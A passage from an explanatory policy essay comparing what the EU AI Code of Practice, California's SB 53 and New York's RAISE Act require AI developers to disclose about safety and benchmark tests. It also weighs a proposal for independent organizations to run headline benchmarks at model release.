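The most direct comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which checks reports from eight developers against the elicitation rule in the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories must use elicitation at least as good as the state of the art, for example by adjusting computing budgets, tools and prompts. The institute found that Anthropic had used flexible token limits in hacking tests and had reported results over five attempts in some weapons tests. Anthropic therefore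 used some of the methods in the rule, but these findings don't show whether it adopted them because of the Code or disclosed enough for someone else to repeat the tests.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, signing the Code of Practice is optional, but EU regulators presume that a company following it complies with the Act. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025. The European Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026, by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

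The Code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires a company to send the Commission's AI Office a confidential report on each model the chapter covers. The report must include every evaluation result relevant to the model's most serious risks, along with the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and how the company ran the tests. The company must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. It may redact the confidential report only where national security law requires it.

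The public is entitled to much less. A company has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and it can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The AI Office could therefore have nearly everything it needs to repeat a test of biological or hacking risks, while outside researchers have only a general description of the result. Neither document has to cover a mathematics benchmark unrelated to those risks.

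The Code's effect also depends on which companies sign it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to the company.

California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the report includes the model's intended uses and restrictions, summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and the role of outside evaluators. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue can publish a simpler report.

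A summary can satisfy this law without stating the prompt, token limit or number of runs. A company can also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

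The largest developers also have to assess the risks of using their models internally. They send only summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are confidential, and CalMatters notes that the public records law does not apply to them.

New York came closest to requiring the details needed to replicate a safety test. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, though the records didn't have to be public. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after reaching an agreement to bring it closer to California's law. The amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, appears to have dropped the replication requirement.

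| Disclosure | What it must contain about tests | Who receives it | Permitted redactions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, full report | Results, methods, scoring, elicitation and sample outputs for serious risks | AI Office | Only those required by national security law | In effect for signatories |
| EU Code, summary | General description of risk assessment results | Public, where necessary | Commercial information and anything that weakens safeguards | In effect for signatories |
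| California, transparency report | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and results | Public | Trade secrets and security | In force |
| California, internal use | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services | – | In force |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | Similar to California's transparency report | Public | Similar to California's | Not yet in force |

The European rules could still help outside researchers if the AI Office published what it learned, for instance that it had repeated a company's test and got a similar score. STREAM already gives companies credit for this kind of confirmation.

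### Independent testing at release

A more ambitious proposal would have outside organizations, rather than developers, run the best-known benchmarks. At least a week before a release, the company would give one of these organizations access to the model and name the benchmarks it wanted to report. The testers would run them with a standard setup and, if the company asked, also with the company's own scaffold and tools. They would publish the results on the day of the release, whether or not the company liked them.

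Part of the case for this is that developers often change their methods. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, and Claude 4 on all 500. It averaged scores over five runs for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and five again for Opus 4.7. Each choice may have been reasonable, but differences between the headline scores can reflect changes in method as well as differences between the models. An outside organization could change its methods too, as long as it stated that old and new scores were not comparable.

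Supporters point to Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash test ratings since 1997. Carmakers objected that no car could get the top rating, and Volvo achieved it five months later. The comparison is encouraging, but a crash tester can buy the same car as any customer, while testers who reach a model over the internet can't easily confirm that it is the version the company will release. Both o3 and GPT-5.5 changed between early testing and release.

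The tests would also be expensive. At $26.54 per task, Artificial Analysis's average for Claude Fable 5.2, five runs of a 500-task benchmark would cost about $66,000 for each setup. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding extra expenses such as agent tests. Simple question-and-answer tests would cost much less, and a company that can afford to train a leading model can afford either kind. Deciding who should pay is harder. The proposal favors nonprofits with money from companies, governments and donors, no dominant funder and no company representatives on their boards. Even then, the testers would depend on companies for early access, as safety evaluators do now.

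Developers would still choose which benchmarks to submit, so they could leave out the ones their models do badly on. A fixed list of benchmarks would prevent this but give developers a stronger reason to train for those tests. ISED similarly warns that overly rigid reporting standards can encourage gaming.

Parts of the proposal already exist. Outside organizations ran most of the coding, office and engineering tests in SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 card, and Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 before its release, but no developer has had outsiders run all its headline benchmarks. The EU Code also requires independent evaluators for tests of serious risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

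Independent testing would help most with models and tests that outsiders can't reach. Testers could run a public benchmark on a version of Mythos without its filters, or run one company's private tests on a rival's model without revealing the questions. They would also have to publish their settings and, where safe, the models' answers. If they published only a percentage, readers could trust it more but still couldn't repeat the test.

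Companies have little reason to volunteer details of their testing, since vague methods make it easier to present a new model as the best. Governments and large businesses could change this by requiring independent test results before signing contracts. A cheaper first step would be for developers to agree on settings for public benchmarks and rerun their current and older models on those settings. Readers would still have to trust each company's own tests, but they would know how to repeat them.
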